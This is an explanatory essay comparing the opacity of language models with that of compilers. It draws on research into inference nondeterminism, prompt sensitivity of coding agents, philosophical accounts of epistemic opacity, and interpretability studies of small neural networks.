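# Is the opacity of AI systems a different trust problem from the opacity of compilers and other complex software?

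## The question and the terms needed to answer it

A compiler is a program that translates source code, the text a programmer writes in a language such as C, into instructions that a processor can run. Few programmers read those instructions. Language models, neural networks that produce text one word or word fragment at a time, now write much of the source code, and some programmers have stopped reading that as well. They defend this by comparing the model to a compiler, whose output they don't read either. Whether the comparison holds is partly a question about software and partly an older philosophical question about when a person may rely on a tool that nobody fully understands.

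### The argument from compilers

Vivek Haldar made an early comparison between large language models (LLMs) and compilers in *LLMs are compilers*, a blog post that quotes remarks from the first weeks of 2023. Just as a compiler turns C++ into machine code, an LLM turns English into C++. Programmers stopped writing assembly language, the human-readable form of machine instructions, once compilers became good enough, and Haldar expected LLMs to become as reliable eventually. By February 2026 others were making the comparison more bluntly. The developer Steve Troughton-Smith wrote of coding agents, which are language models that write, run and revise programs with little human intervention: "Like it or not, these agents are the new compilers." Troughton-Smith expected people to stop reviewing the agents' code manually, just as nobody audits a compiler's output. Another developer, Peter Steinberger,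 wrote "most code I don't read" and reported already working this way.

Reece (2026), in *Read the code*, quotes both and gives the standard reply that compilers are deterministic. Reece adds that a programmer who feeds in C can be confident of correct machine code, and that a compiler never makes decisions about an app's design. These are three separate claims. A tool could give the same wrong output every time, or correct output that differs from run to run. Other sources also group separate claims together. *I still care about the code* (2025), an article from the consultancy Thoughtworks, credits compilers with "repeatable, predictable output" as though the two words meant the same thing. Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025) starts from determinism and moves within a paragraph to semantic preservation, the property that a translated program behaves as the source language's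 definition says the source program must.

Programmers on forums have a counter-reply. The randomness in a language model comes from a random-number generator, and computers usually generate such numbers by a fixed calculation from a starting value called a seed. Anyone who controls the seed and holds everything else constant can make the model return the same text for the same request. Yet a programmer who refused to run unread AI code would hardly accept it just because somebody had fixed the seed, since the model would seem no less of a black box. If so, the difference given in the standard reply is the wrong one, or at least not the one that worries people.

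Haldar gives a different answer to the standard reply in *But LLMs are not deterministic!* He accepts that LLMs are random but denies that this disqualifies them. Ordinary computers already contain parts whose behaviour varies from run to run, such as caches and multithreaded programs, and engineers build dependable systems from them using specifications, tests and feedback.

### What a compiler does

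Here is a complete function in C:

```
int add(int x, int y) {
  return x + y;
}
```

It takes two whole numbers and gives back their sum. A processor cannot run this text. *Study Notes* (2026) shows what Clang, a widely used compiler, makes of it for the x86 processors found in most servers. With optimisation switched off, Clang produces eight instructions, 18 bytes in all, which copy x and y into memory, load x back, add y to it and return. With optimisation on, it produces two instructions:

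```
8d 04 37    leal (%rdi,%rsi), %eax
c3          retq
```

The left column holds the bytes that the processor reads, and the right column shows the same instructions in assembly language. Neither instruction is an ordinary "add". The first, `lea` ("load effective address"), is officially for working out locations in memory, but here it adds two numbers. *Addressing the adding situation* (Godbolt, 2025) explains that the x86 "add" overwrites one of the two numbers, whereas `lea` produces the same sum but leaves both intact and puts the result somewhere else, so one `lea` can often replace two instructions.

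Other rewritings differ more from the source. In *Optimizations in C++ Compilers*, Godbolt shows a compiler replacing division by three: the program instead multiplies by 2,863,311,531 and shifts the result by 33 binary places, because processors multiply much faster than they divide. People wrote the rules for such substitutions, and the language's definition determines what the resulting program must compute.

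### How a language model produces text

A language model takes the text so far and calculates a probability for each token that could come next. Tokens are words or pieces of words. The calculation is long and uses the input tokens and the model's weights, which are numbers inside the network that are set by training, not written by hand. During training, a program shows the network a great deal of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that came next. Further rounds of training fit the model to following instructions. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example of Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters (the weights and a related kind of number), and say that the largest models have many trillions.

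Their worked example starts from the words "So long and thanks for". The network gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, and smaller values to other words. A program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. If it draws "all", the program adds that word to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, where "the" now has a probability of 0.77. This loop, which generates program code as well as prose, continues until the model produces a token that marks the end.

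A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. The network's raw output is a score for each token, and the usual formula turns the scores u into probabilities p at temperature T:

p(i) = exp(u(i) / T) / Σ exp(u(j) / T), summing over every token j in the vocabulary.

A low T stretches the gaps between scores, so that the leading token takes nearly all the probability, and a high T flattens them. For a toy vocabulary of four words the effect looks like this:

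| Next word | Score | T = 0.1 | T = 1 | T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

The formula is undefined at T = 0, but by convention that setting means always taking the highest-scoring token. Customers of commercial models often cannot choose it. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) say that setting the temperature in a request to Claude Haiku 5.5, launched in October 2026, can return an error. In *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a contributor to OpenAI's developer forum lists OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, as generally not allowing such settings.

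### Opacity, and to whom

People call a process a "black box" when they can see its inputs and outputs but not its insides. Philosophers of science use a more careful term, epistemic opacity, which comes from Paul Humphreys. In 2004 he applied it to computer simulations in which most steps "are not open to direct inspection and verification" (quoted in Doboszewski and Elder 2026, *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*). Most writers now start from the definition in Humphreys (2009), *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. A process is opaque to an agent X at a time t if and only if there is at least one epistemically relevant element of the process that X does not know at t. Roughly, an element is epistemically relevant if it helps to justify the result. Humphreys lets the details vary with the kind of process, and observes that a step in a proof may count as part of the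 justification for one reader and be too trivial to mention for another.

The definition makes opacity relative to a particular person at a particular time, which most loose talk about opaque AI leaves out. Bookbinding is opaque in this sense to nearly everyone, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) points out in its 2026 revision, and so are the workings of one's own computer. The entry also cites the philosopher Ramón Alvarado's complaint that calling a technology opaque in this sense reveals nothing distinctive about it. That seems right, so observing that compilers and language models are both opaque settles very little about whether they pose the same trust problem.

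Opacity can also decrease as someone studies a system. Godbolt wrote a short C function that uses a loop to add up the whole numbers below a given value v. Clang's output contained no loop, just a few arithmetic instructions. Godbolt had worked with compilers for more than twenty years, but admits in *When compilers surprise you* (2025) to having had no idea at first how the output worked. Some algebra made it mostly clear by showing that the instructions computed v(v − 1)/2, the textbook formula for the sum. Godbolt still could not say for certain why Clang uses that exact sequence of instructions, though a developer of Clang's optimiser might have known.

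Humphreys also has a stronger notion of opacity. A process is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all the relevant elements. Humphreys thinks most simulations are essentially opaque to humans because the computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand in practice. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, objects to including speed, because even the simplest sum on a modern computer happens too fast to follow, yet anyone can examine the steps afterwards. This is a good objection. It means that compilers and AI models aren't alike in opacity merely because both run too fast to watch, and it leaves complexity as the source of the problem.

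Opacity can also differ between groups. A working programmer may know nothing about how Clang selects instructions, while Clang's developers collectively know a great deal. A company may withhold a model's weights from its customers but not from its own engineers. Doboszewski and Elder distinguish this kind of opacity, which affects only some users, from opacity that comes from the complexity of the computation and affects everybody equally. Creel and another philosopher, Anders Søgaard, subdivide opacity by what is unknown. For the purpose of comparing tools, a process is opaque to a person or group that does not, or cannot, know its relevant steps.

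### Deterministic and predictable

A process is deterministic if it gives the same output every time for the same complete input. The complete input is everything the output depends on. For a compiler, that includes its version and settings as well as the source code; for a language model, it includes the seed as well as the request. A process is predictable if someone can say something useful about its output without running it. A process can have both properties, either one alone, or neither, though programmers tend to use the two words interchangeably.

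Sorting a list of names is deterministic, because the same names always come out in the same order, and predictable, because anyone can tell beforehand that Adams will come before Baker. A throw of a fair die is neither, at least for a player who wants to know which face will come up.

A slightly noisy thermometer is predictable without being deterministic. In water held at 20 degrees, it may read 20.1, then 19.9, then 20.0. Nobody can predict the last digit, but the readings stay close enough to 20 for everyday use.

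The remaining combination, deterministic and unpredictable, is the least familiar. One example is a chaotic map that repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). The rule contains no randomness. Starting from 0.2, twenty rounds give about 0.82, but starting from 0.200001, they give about 0.03. Someone who knows the starting value only to five decimal places can therefore say almost nothing about the twentieth result, and even with the exact value they would still have to do the arithmetic.

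Predictability also depends on which feature of the output a person cares about. A single throw of the die is hard to predict, but the average of a thousand throws will almost certainly be close to 3.5. Someone new to x86 would probably guess wrong about the instructions Clang produces for the `add` function, but could correctly predict that the program will return 3 when given 1 and 2. If a language model is asked for the same function, the comments and layout may change from one run to the next, but most people would confidently expect the code to contain x + y.

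### Reliance, trust and the possible answers

Philosophers usually distinguish trusting someone from merely relying on something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, Annette Baier's test is whether a failure can be a betrayal or only a disappointment. An alarm clock that breaks disappoints its owner but doesn't betray them. Programmers speak of "trusting" both compilers and AI models, but they need to justify only their reliance on them.

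People who have thought about the comparison give several incompatible answers:

- AI opacity differs because language models pick their outputs partly at random, and compilers do not.
- It differs because a small change in a request can change a model's output greatly, in ways nobody can foresee.
- It differs because neural networks are too large for any person or group to follow.
- It differs because a compiler has a specification, an independent statement of which outputs count as correct, and a request in English usually comes with none.
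- It differs because engineers can find and repair a fault in a compiler, and cannot do the same for a fault in a set of weights.
- It does not differ, since all large software is opaque to nearly everyone who depends on it.
- Opacity is beside the point, because a good enough record of correct results justifies reliance whether or not anyone understands the process, a view that philosophers call computational reliabilism.

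## A language model made repeatable, and a compiler made random

At temperature 0, a language model chooses its words without randomness, so the same request should always produce the same text. Users of commercial models often found that it didn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article by Horace He for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, traced the remaining variation to its source and removed it. The resulting model differed from an ordinary one in almost nothing but its repeatability, which makes it a good test of the standard reply about compilers.

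### Where the variation comes from

Computers usually store fractional numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. This means the order in which numbers are added can change their sum. If a machine that keeps three digits adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. Real machines keep more digits, so the discrepancies are usually tiny, but they are common. Thinking Machines Lab took eight numbers whose true sum is zero, added them in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

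A language model's scores come from billions of additions like these. The lab rejects many engineers' assumption that the order varied because a GPU, the type of chip that runs most language models, splits the work among many cores, which finish at unpredictable moments. Some routines add numbers in the order they arrive, but producing text doesn't normally require them. When the lab multiplied the same two large grids of numbers on a GPU a thousand times, the results matched to the last bit.

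The order of addition can change with the number of requests from other customers. A server processes requests in batches to use the chip more efficiently, and the batch size rises and falls with traffic. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with a sum of four numbers, a + b + c + d. If a request is alone, one core computes a + b, another computes c + d, and the chip adds the two results. If four requests arrive together, there is enough work to give each core whole requests, so a single core adds a, b, c and d from left to right. The two methods can round differently, so a busier server may calculate slightly different scores for the same request.

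Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found effects from the number of neighbouring requests but never from the words in them. Cankaya also found truly random behaviour in a few routines that add numbers in the order they arrive. These routines are for models with compressed weights and have become rare.

Whether the system is deterministic depends on what counts as its input. If the server receives the same requests in the same batches, it returns the same outputs. But a customer who sends one of those requests can't see or control the rest of the batch, so they can get different outputs for the same request.

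To measure the variation, the lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The two continuations must have had nearly equal scores, so a rounding difference could put either one first. After that, the model was continuing two different texts, and later near-ties split them further.

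The lab then replaced the addition routines with ones that add in a fixed order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out the same.

### What repeatability costs

The first version took 55 seconds instead of 26 to produce 1,000 short answers on a smaller model. A better routine for attention, the part of the network that relates each token to earlier ones, cut that to 42 seconds. Later the same month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported that a repeatable mode for SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, was mostly 25 to 45 percent slower than the normal mode.

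Estimates from 2026 of how much repeatability slows a model vary widely. *LLM-42* (2026) considered a server handling eleven requests, only one of which needed repeatable output. All eleven had to go through the slower routines, and tokens produced per second fell by 56 percent. It suggested that this may be why people used repeatable inference mainly for debugging and verification. Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74 percent with the repeatable mode of vLLM, another popular serving program. Yet *EigenAI* (2026) reported that waiting time rose by only about 1.8 percent, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese model, describes repeatable routines for both training and use with "minimal performance overhead".

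The most informative comparison is in *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, November 2026), which describes a system that keeps most of the fast routines and fixes in advance only the few settings that would otherwise depend on the batch. The system took 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token on two open models, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the modes built into SGLang and vLLM. It is less flexible, because settings tuned for one kind of traffic can be slow for another. These figures are not strictly comparable, because models, chips and workloads differ, but they are consistent with the conclusion in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) that exact repeatability is a "tractable engineering problem rather than a fundamental limit".

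Turning on a "deterministic" setting doesn't always make the results repeatable, though. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) compared the raw scores when the same request ran in different batches, when the server processed the prompt in pieces, and when it reused stored calculations. They tested four configurations of vLLM and SGLang meant to be repeatable. With one small Llama model, three of the four matched every time. With a small Gemma model, all four produced mismatches in every category of comparison. The researchers' own system, whose design they checked with machine-verified proofs, matched in all 5,488 comparisons but was slower than SGLang's repeatable mode. *Batch Invariance*, vLLM's documentation for its repeatable mode, still labels the mode a beta feature.

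Even a perfect guarantee of repeatable output covers only one configuration. A new chip, a software update or a new version of the model can change the text again.

### What the fix leaves unchanged

Xin and colleagues also tested whether repeatability affects accuracy. They gave two models 1,319 grade-school math problems at three levels of server load, first in SGLang's normal mode and then in its built-in repeatable mode.

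| Model | Mode | Texts that changed with load | Final answers that changed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | normal | 790 | 33 | 93.7–94.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | repeatable | 0 | 0 | 93.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | normal | 484 | 16 | 94.6–94.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | repeatable | 0 | 0 | 94.7% |

The repeatable Qwen model still got 84 problems wrong, and they were the same 84 at every load. Anyone with a reason to check the normal model's answers has the same reason to check the repeatable model's answers.

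Fixing the seed at a higher temperature has a similar effect. Suppose a model writes a correct program for some task in nine draws out of ten. With a fixed seed, the model repeats the same draw on every run. Before anyone has checked the program, the chance that it is wrong is still one in ten. Once someone has tested it, they know what the next run will produce, but only for that exact request.

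Qin and colleagues describe an extreme case, a system that gives every token a score of zero and always outputs token number zero. It satisfies their definition of deterministic inference perfectly but is useless.

The fix also doesn't make the model less opaque. With it, an engineer can reproduce the calculation that put "Queens" ahead of "New York City", but still can't say what in the weights made the two scores so close, or why either scored highly.

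### A compiler that picks at random

Van Doren proposes the opposite experiment in *Nondeterminism's not the problem*. A compiler makes many choices that programmers rarely care about, such as which register (a small, fast storage slot in the processor) should hold which value. If a compiler made these choices with a random-number generator, two compilations of the same source would almost certainly give different machine code, but the compiler would be just as useful.

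The `add` function from the previous section shows why. Instead of Clang's single `lea`, a compiler could also copy x into the result register and then use the ordinary `add` instruction. If it chose between the two at random, nobody could predict which bytes it would produce, but the function would still return the right sum.

Some compilers randomise their output for security. If every copy of a program has the same internal layout, an attack that works on one copy will work on all of them. Software-diversity compilers therefore vary details such as register choice, function order or the padding between instructions from one copy to the next. The Linux kernel has a related build option that shuffles the fields in certain data structures.

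Much more variation is accidental. *Stochastic/Deterministic*, a blog post about randomness in software, mentions builds that differ because the tools recorded the time, read files in a different order or generated random numbers. According to the post, these differences usually don't matter, but take a great deal of work to track down when they do. Haldar's *But LLMs are not deterministic!* adds just-in-time compilers, which translate a program while it runs and use data about that run to decide which parts to optimise. Millions of people depend on these compilers whenever they open a web page.

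So determinism is neither sufficient nor necessary for justified reliance. The Qwen model still needs checking even though it is repeatable, while the randomised compiler needs no more checking than an ordinary one. The compiler's outputs vary only in ways that don't affect the program's results, because each must do what the source code means. Van Doren's explanation is that programming languages have defined meanings and prompts do not. Whether or not that is right, the standard reply rests on determinism, which engineers can add to a language model or remove from a compiler without changing how much anyone should trust either.

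### What repeatability is good for

People who insist on determinism still have a practical case. The software author Martin Fowler, quoted in *LLMs bring a new nature of abstraction*, recalls that he could compile a Fortran function a hundred times and get "the exact same bugs". With a language model, he can't just store his prompts and expect the same behaviour each time. O'Reilly's *Can Language Models Replace Compilers?* argues that programmers need a reliable statement of exactly what their software does. If the software might do something else after the next compilation, they can't maintain or debug it, and a company can't build a business on it. Trail of Bits points out that updating the model changes its behaviour even at temperature 0.

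This objection is strong when a team keeps only its prompts and has a model write the program again for every release, but much weaker when the team keeps the code. According to the post that quotes Fowler, the non-determinism ends when a programmer saves the generated code and uses that. The saved program stays the same until someone changes it. A team could use a randomising compiler in the same way, by testing one build and shipping it.

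The critics' own examples also suggest that variation isn't their main worry. Trail of Bits asked three leading models to translate a C function that returns n + 1 into Python, and all three gave the same code. Trail of Bits objected that none of them had pointed out that the two languages treat very large numbers differently. Birgitta Böckeler, in *I still care about the code*, says that using language models requires constant risk assessment because they are non-deterministic. She assesses how much damage a fault would do, how probable it is, and how likely someone is to notice it. A deterministic model with the same error rate would require the same assessment. Repeatability could make a fault easier to notice, because it would recur, but wouldn't change how probable the fault is or how much damage it would do.

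Repeatability clearly helps with debugging. An engineer who can reproduce a failure can change one thing at a time until it disappears. If the output also varies with traffic, the engineer can't tell whether a change fixed the fault or the server was just less busy. vLLM lists debugging first among the uses of its repeatable mode.

Repeatability can matter even more in training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, and its weights are adjusted according to the rewards those answers receive. The adjustment uses the probability that the model gave to each token. Usually one program generates the answers and another recalculates the probabilities, and the two may round differently. Xin and colleagues found that these tiny differences made a small model much worse when they trained it with a recipe already known to be fragile. With the usual routines, its average reward fell from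 0.733 to 0.436 in about 200 steps, and its success rate on a mathematics competition dropped from 29.2 to 8.5 percent. When both programs used the same routines and settings, so that every probability agreed exactly, training stayed stable and the reward reached 0.843.

The third use is audit. Suppose two rival countries agree to limit what they do with their AI chips, and an inspector wants to check that a data centre ran only the work it declared. The inspector can rerun a sample and compare the outputs. If the outputs vary slightly between runs, the operator can blame any mismatch on rounding, and could even hide messages in the variation. Cankaya found that, apart from the rare routines that are truly random, the outputs match bit for bit once the inspector knows the model, hardware, software and batch size. Most of these stay fixed while a model is in use, so the operator need only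 record one extra number, the batch size, each time the network runs. Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and reproduces the rounding of several kinds of Nvidia GPU, so the inspector doesn't need the same chips. The inspector can then use the rounding errors to identify the equipment.

Compiled programs allow similar checks, and David A. Wheeler used repeatable compilation to test whether someone had tampered with a compiler. In both cases, a match shows that the declared process produced the output, but not that the process was good.

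### Small changes to a request

Rounding differences also occur in spreadsheets, where they seldom matter. They matter in a language model because each token affects the ones after it. If two candidate tokens have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can reverse their order and change all the text that follows. The small difference in the previous section's chaotic map grew with each round, but a language model's output may stay identical for 102 tokens before a word changes.

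Variation in a model's output is a problem for users who need identical text, but mostly not for users who only need a correct answer. In the mathematics test, server load changed the Qwen model's text on 60 percent of the problems but its final answer on only 2.5 percent. In the Feynman experiment, the first difference was between two true statements, since Queens is part of New York City.

Two people rarely word a request the same way, and these differences change the input far more than rounding does. In an early study, *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) found that a model's accuracy could depend heavily on prompt formatting that should not have affected the answer. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) attributes much of the sensitivity measured in such studies to the scoring methods. For instance, a scoring program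 that accepts only the letter "B" will mark "the second option" as wrong, so a prompt that leads the model to answer in full sentences will seem to make it less accurate.

Programming offers a better test, because researchers can run the code and see whether it works. In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) started from 381 bug reports and feature requests for existing software. Such reports are usually long and formal, but most of the 718 real requests to coding agents the researchers examined were short and casual. They had a model rewrite the reports in a casual style without removing information, then gave both versions to coding agents based on four models. Across eight comparisons, the share of solved tasks changed by between −3.9 and +0.9 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Leaving out information had a much larger effect. Removing the description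 of what the program should do from bug reports lowered the success rate by 8 points on average, and the drop was significant for all four models.

Other work suggests the same. *From Failing to Passing* (2026), which reviews earlier experiments, cites one in which ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete task descriptions cut the success rate by 20 to 40 percent. Human programmers would struggle with such descriptions too. But the paper also cites studies in which small changes of wording led models to write incorrect code. Kim and colleagues' result may therefore not hold for every model and task, and they didn't test the strongest models available in 2026.

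An average success rate can also hide changes on individual tasks. If rewording made an agent fail at twenty tasks it had passed before and succeed at twenty it had failed, the rate would stay the same, but someone who cared about one of those tasks would see a different result.

A request to a coding agent also includes the existing code the agent has to work on. Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, rewrote that code without changing what it did. They used 14 kinds of rewriting, such as swapping the branches of an if-statement, renaming local variables and inserting code that never runs. To separate the effect of the rewriting from ordinary variation between runs, they tested two agent programs with four models each on 54 tasks, running every combination 20 times on the original code and once on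 each of 20 rewritten versions. Success rates fell in 13 of 16 set-ups, significantly in six, and by at most 6.7 points.

Three tasks accounted for about two-thirds of that largest fall. Some of the fall had an understandable cause. In one case the agent searched the code for a word from the bug report and found useless lines containing that word, which the researchers had planted as decoys. A person might have made the same mistake. Still, a compiler given the same rewritten code would have produced a program that behaved exactly as before.

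Compilers are sensitive to some small changes. Replacing the plus sign in `x + y` with a minus sign changes what the function does, as it should. But a C programmer can tell in advance that many other changes won't. The compiler discards comments, and outside quoted text it treats several spaces like one, so anyone may tidy a program's layout without testing it again.

This assurance has gaps. C leaves some operations undefined, so the compiler may assume they never happen. One of them is adding 1 to the largest whole number that a variable can hold. Without optimisation, a test of whether x + 1 is greater than x may come out false for that number, because the sum wraps round to a negative value. An optimising compiler may replace the test with "true". Changing the compiler settings can therefore change how a program behaves even when its source code stays the same. If a faulty program reads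 past the end of a list, it gets whatever is next to the list in memory, so adding an unrelated variable can also make the fault appear or disappear.

Compilers also don't have to preserve some properties of code. For example, code that handles passwords should take the same time whatever the password is, because an attacker may be able to work out the password from differences in timing. Trail of Bits notes that most languages give programmers no way to ask for this, and that until recently there was no good way to make a compiler preserve it. The company has since added a way to do this to LLVM, the set of compiler tools that includes Clang.

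Compilers and language models still differ in how predictable the effects of small changes are. A programming language's definition determines which small changes are harmless in every program that avoids undefined operations, so someone who rewords a comment in a C file knows that the program will behave as before. For language models, researchers have only averages over a few hundred tasks. Someone who rewords a request to a coding agent can reasonably expect an equally good program most of the time, but has no rule for telling whether that particular change will matter.

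## A tiny neural network and a million-line program

A C programmer knows that rewording a comment is harmless because somebody wrote the rule that discards comments. Researchers can't read such rules out of a language model's weights, which nobody wrote, and a common explanation is that there are too many weights. A compiler is also too long for one person to read, so if size makes a model opaque, compilers and language models pose the same kind of problem to different degrees.

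### Søgaard's test

Søgaard separates two kinds of opacity. A model is inference-opaque if experts who inspect it can't say why, in general, it gives a particular output for a particular input. It is training-opaque if they can't say how the training data produced its weights. He then considers five properties of neural networks that people have blamed for one or the other:

- size: they have a great many parameters
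- continuity: they calculate with fractional quantities, where a simple rule might use only yes and no
- nonlinearity: their output is not just a weighted sum of their inputs
- instrumentality: the numbers inside them have no meaning assigned in advance
- incrementality: training adjusts the weights a little at a time, on small batches of examples in a particular order.

To test whether a property makes a neural network opaque, Søgaard starts with a model that everybody finds transparent, adds the property, and checks whether the model becomes opaque. He points out that the reverse test, removing the property from a neural network to see whether it becomes clear, fails if opacity has several causes. Similarly, a book on a difficult subject may still be hard to read after its sentences are shortened, even though long sentences were part of the trouble.

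His main example is a decision tree, a set of nested questions that a program derives from data. This one sorts red and blue boxes and cylinders:

```
if the object is red:
    if it is a cylinder, answer 1; otherwise answer 0
if the object is blue:
    if it is a cylinder, answer 0; otherwise answer 1
```

A model can be nonlinear and still easy to understand, as this tree is. Anyone can see why it gives a blue box a 1, but no linear model can do what it does. A linear model would assign points to each colour and shape, add them up, and answer 1 if the total passed some threshold. The two objects that should get a 1, a red cylinder and a blue box, have one red, one blue, one cylinder and one box between them. So do the two that should not, a red box and a blue cylinder. The two pairs therefore have equal combined points, which would be impossible if both objects in the first pair were above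 the threshold and both in the second were below it.

Continuity doesn't make a tree opaque either, since a question about whether someone is over six feet tall makes it no harder to follow. Nor does instrumentality, since a tree stays clear when one of its questions concerns a compound quantity, such as a mass calculated from volume and density. Size does make a tree opaque, because with a million nested questions, each would still be readable, but nobody could explain why the tree generally gives the answers it does.

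Training-opacity, however, comes from incremental training rather than size. A simple classifier might store how often each word occurs in favourable film reviews, and anyone with the reviews can recompute any one of those numbers, however many the classifier stores. But when a program adjusts weights after each batch of data, the result can depend on the order of the batches, so even a network with two weights is training-opaque if nobody recorded that order. Søgaard allows an exception for methods that provably reach the same result in any order.

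Søgaard concludes that nothing about the opacity of neural networks is unique to them, because other kinds of learned model can also be huge or depend on the order of their data. A critic could reply that the five properties might cause opacity only in combination, which a test that adds one at a time would miss. Søgaard answers that other types of model combine several of these properties and are transparent when small, and that he has found no small inference-opaque model in the literature. He conjectures that none exist.

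### Addition on a circle

A single counterexample would refute the conjecture, and researchers have studied some very small networks closely. The best-known study is *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained a one-layer transformer, a miniature of the type of network behind most language models, to add numbers as if on a clock with 113 hours instead of 12. Its published dimensions imply a little over 200,000 parameters. They trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible sums, and it soon got all of those right while still failing on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100 percent, so it could no longer have been relying on memorised answers alone.

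The calculation it performed is easiest to follow on an ordinary clock. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is at angle A = 270° and 5 is at B = 150°. The network represents each number by the cosine and sine of its angle and combines them with two school formulas:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

Here cos A is 0, sin A is −1, cos B is −0.87 and sin B is 0.5. The formulas give 0.5 and 0.87, which are the cosine and sine of 60°, or 2 o'clock. The network then scores each possible answer, at angle C, as cos(A + B − C). The score is 1 for 2 o'clock, 0.87 for 1 and 3 o'clock, and −1 for 8 o'clock.

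On a single clock with 113 hours, the numbers next to the right answer would score 0.998, barely less than the right answer's 1. The network avoids this problem by using five clocks at once. Adding 1 moves the hand 14/113 of the way round the first clock, and 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 of the way round the others. The right answer scores 1 on every clock, while a wrong answer that comes close on one clock is usually far off on another. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the numbers next to it would each score about −2.

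Five researchers needed several analyses to find this. They noticed that activity throughout the network rose and fell regularly as the inputs changed. They then applied a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves, and found that the network's representation of its inputs used only six of 56 possible frequencies, one of which hardly mattered later in the network. The weights that produce the final scores were almost entirely sines and cosines at the other five. To check that the network depended on these five, the researchers deleted them, and performance fell to chance. Performance improved slightly when they instead deleted the other 95 percent of frequencies.

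Even then the explanation was incomplete. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), published almost two years later, notes that the earlier work had described what the network's main layer of neurons calculated but not how, and tries to explain the how. Networks trained on this task also don't all use the same method. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes a second one, known as the "pizza" algorithm, and *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews evidence that changing the training settings changes which mechanism appears. But *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) found the clock method in a much larger system, GPT-J, an early language model with six billion parameters.

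### How small is small?

Søgaard could fairly say that a network with 200,000 parameters isn't small. *AlgZoo* is a harder case for him. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, released this collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters in January 2026. ARC has spent the longest on a family of networks that take a list of numbers and output the position of the second-largest.

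The simplest of these takes two numbers and has ten parameters. ARC's researchers calculated from the weights that it should fail about once in 13,000 tries, very close to its measured error rate. They think they more or less fully understand a version with 32 parameters. The next one they tried has 432 parameters, takes ten numbers, and is right 95.3 percent of the time. They identified the jobs of five of its sixteen neurons. For instance, one tracks the largest number before the latest, and another holds how much the latest number raised the maximum. The analysis stalled on the other eleven neurons, most of which have dense connections to one another.

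ARC counts an analysis as a good explanation only if it lets someone calculate the network's accuracy from its weights at least as well as they could estimate it by running examples with the same amount of computing. Søgaard asks only that experts can say why, in general, the network gives the answers it does, and ARC's researchers can say part of that. So the 432-parameter network does not clearly refute the conjecture. But if the conjecture's defenders reply that 432 parameters is still not small, they risk making it true by definition, because "small" would then mean whatever size people happen to understand.

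Another comparison in ARC's work avoids the problem of where to draw the line. After studying the trained network, the researchers designed one by hand for the same task. It has 22 neurons and is right 99 percent of the time. By the same formula, the trained network has 432 parameters and the hand-designed one has 726. The larger network is the one they understand, because they built it around the single idea of recomputing the maximum with each number left out in turn.

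Parameter count is therefore a poor measure of the size that matters. A regular structure has a short accurate description even if it contains many numbers, while a tangled one may not. Søgaard makes a similar point when he compares explaining a network to summarising a long book, where a shorter summary leaves out more. None of this refutes his claim that a large enough model is inference-opaque, but it seems doubtful that size is the only cause, and he says he has no proof that it is.

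### What a compiler's authors know

GCC and LLVM, the two most widely used C compiler families, each have millions of lines of code. Someone who read a thousand lines every day would need almost three years to read each million, and developers would have changed much of the code by then. Such a program is opaque to any one person by Søgaard's test.

A million-line program is much less opaque to its developers as a group than to any one of them. Godbolt, the compiler expert from the first section, couldn't say why Clang used one exact sequence of instructions to add up the numbers below v, but LLVM's source code contains at least part of the answer. The routine that works out such formulas multiplies with extra binary digits and divides afterwards. In a long comment, a developer explained that the product may be too big for the processor's usual number of digits, and that halving it after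 the extra digits are lost would give a wrong result. The project's records also show who made each change and when, so a reader can often ask the person responsible.

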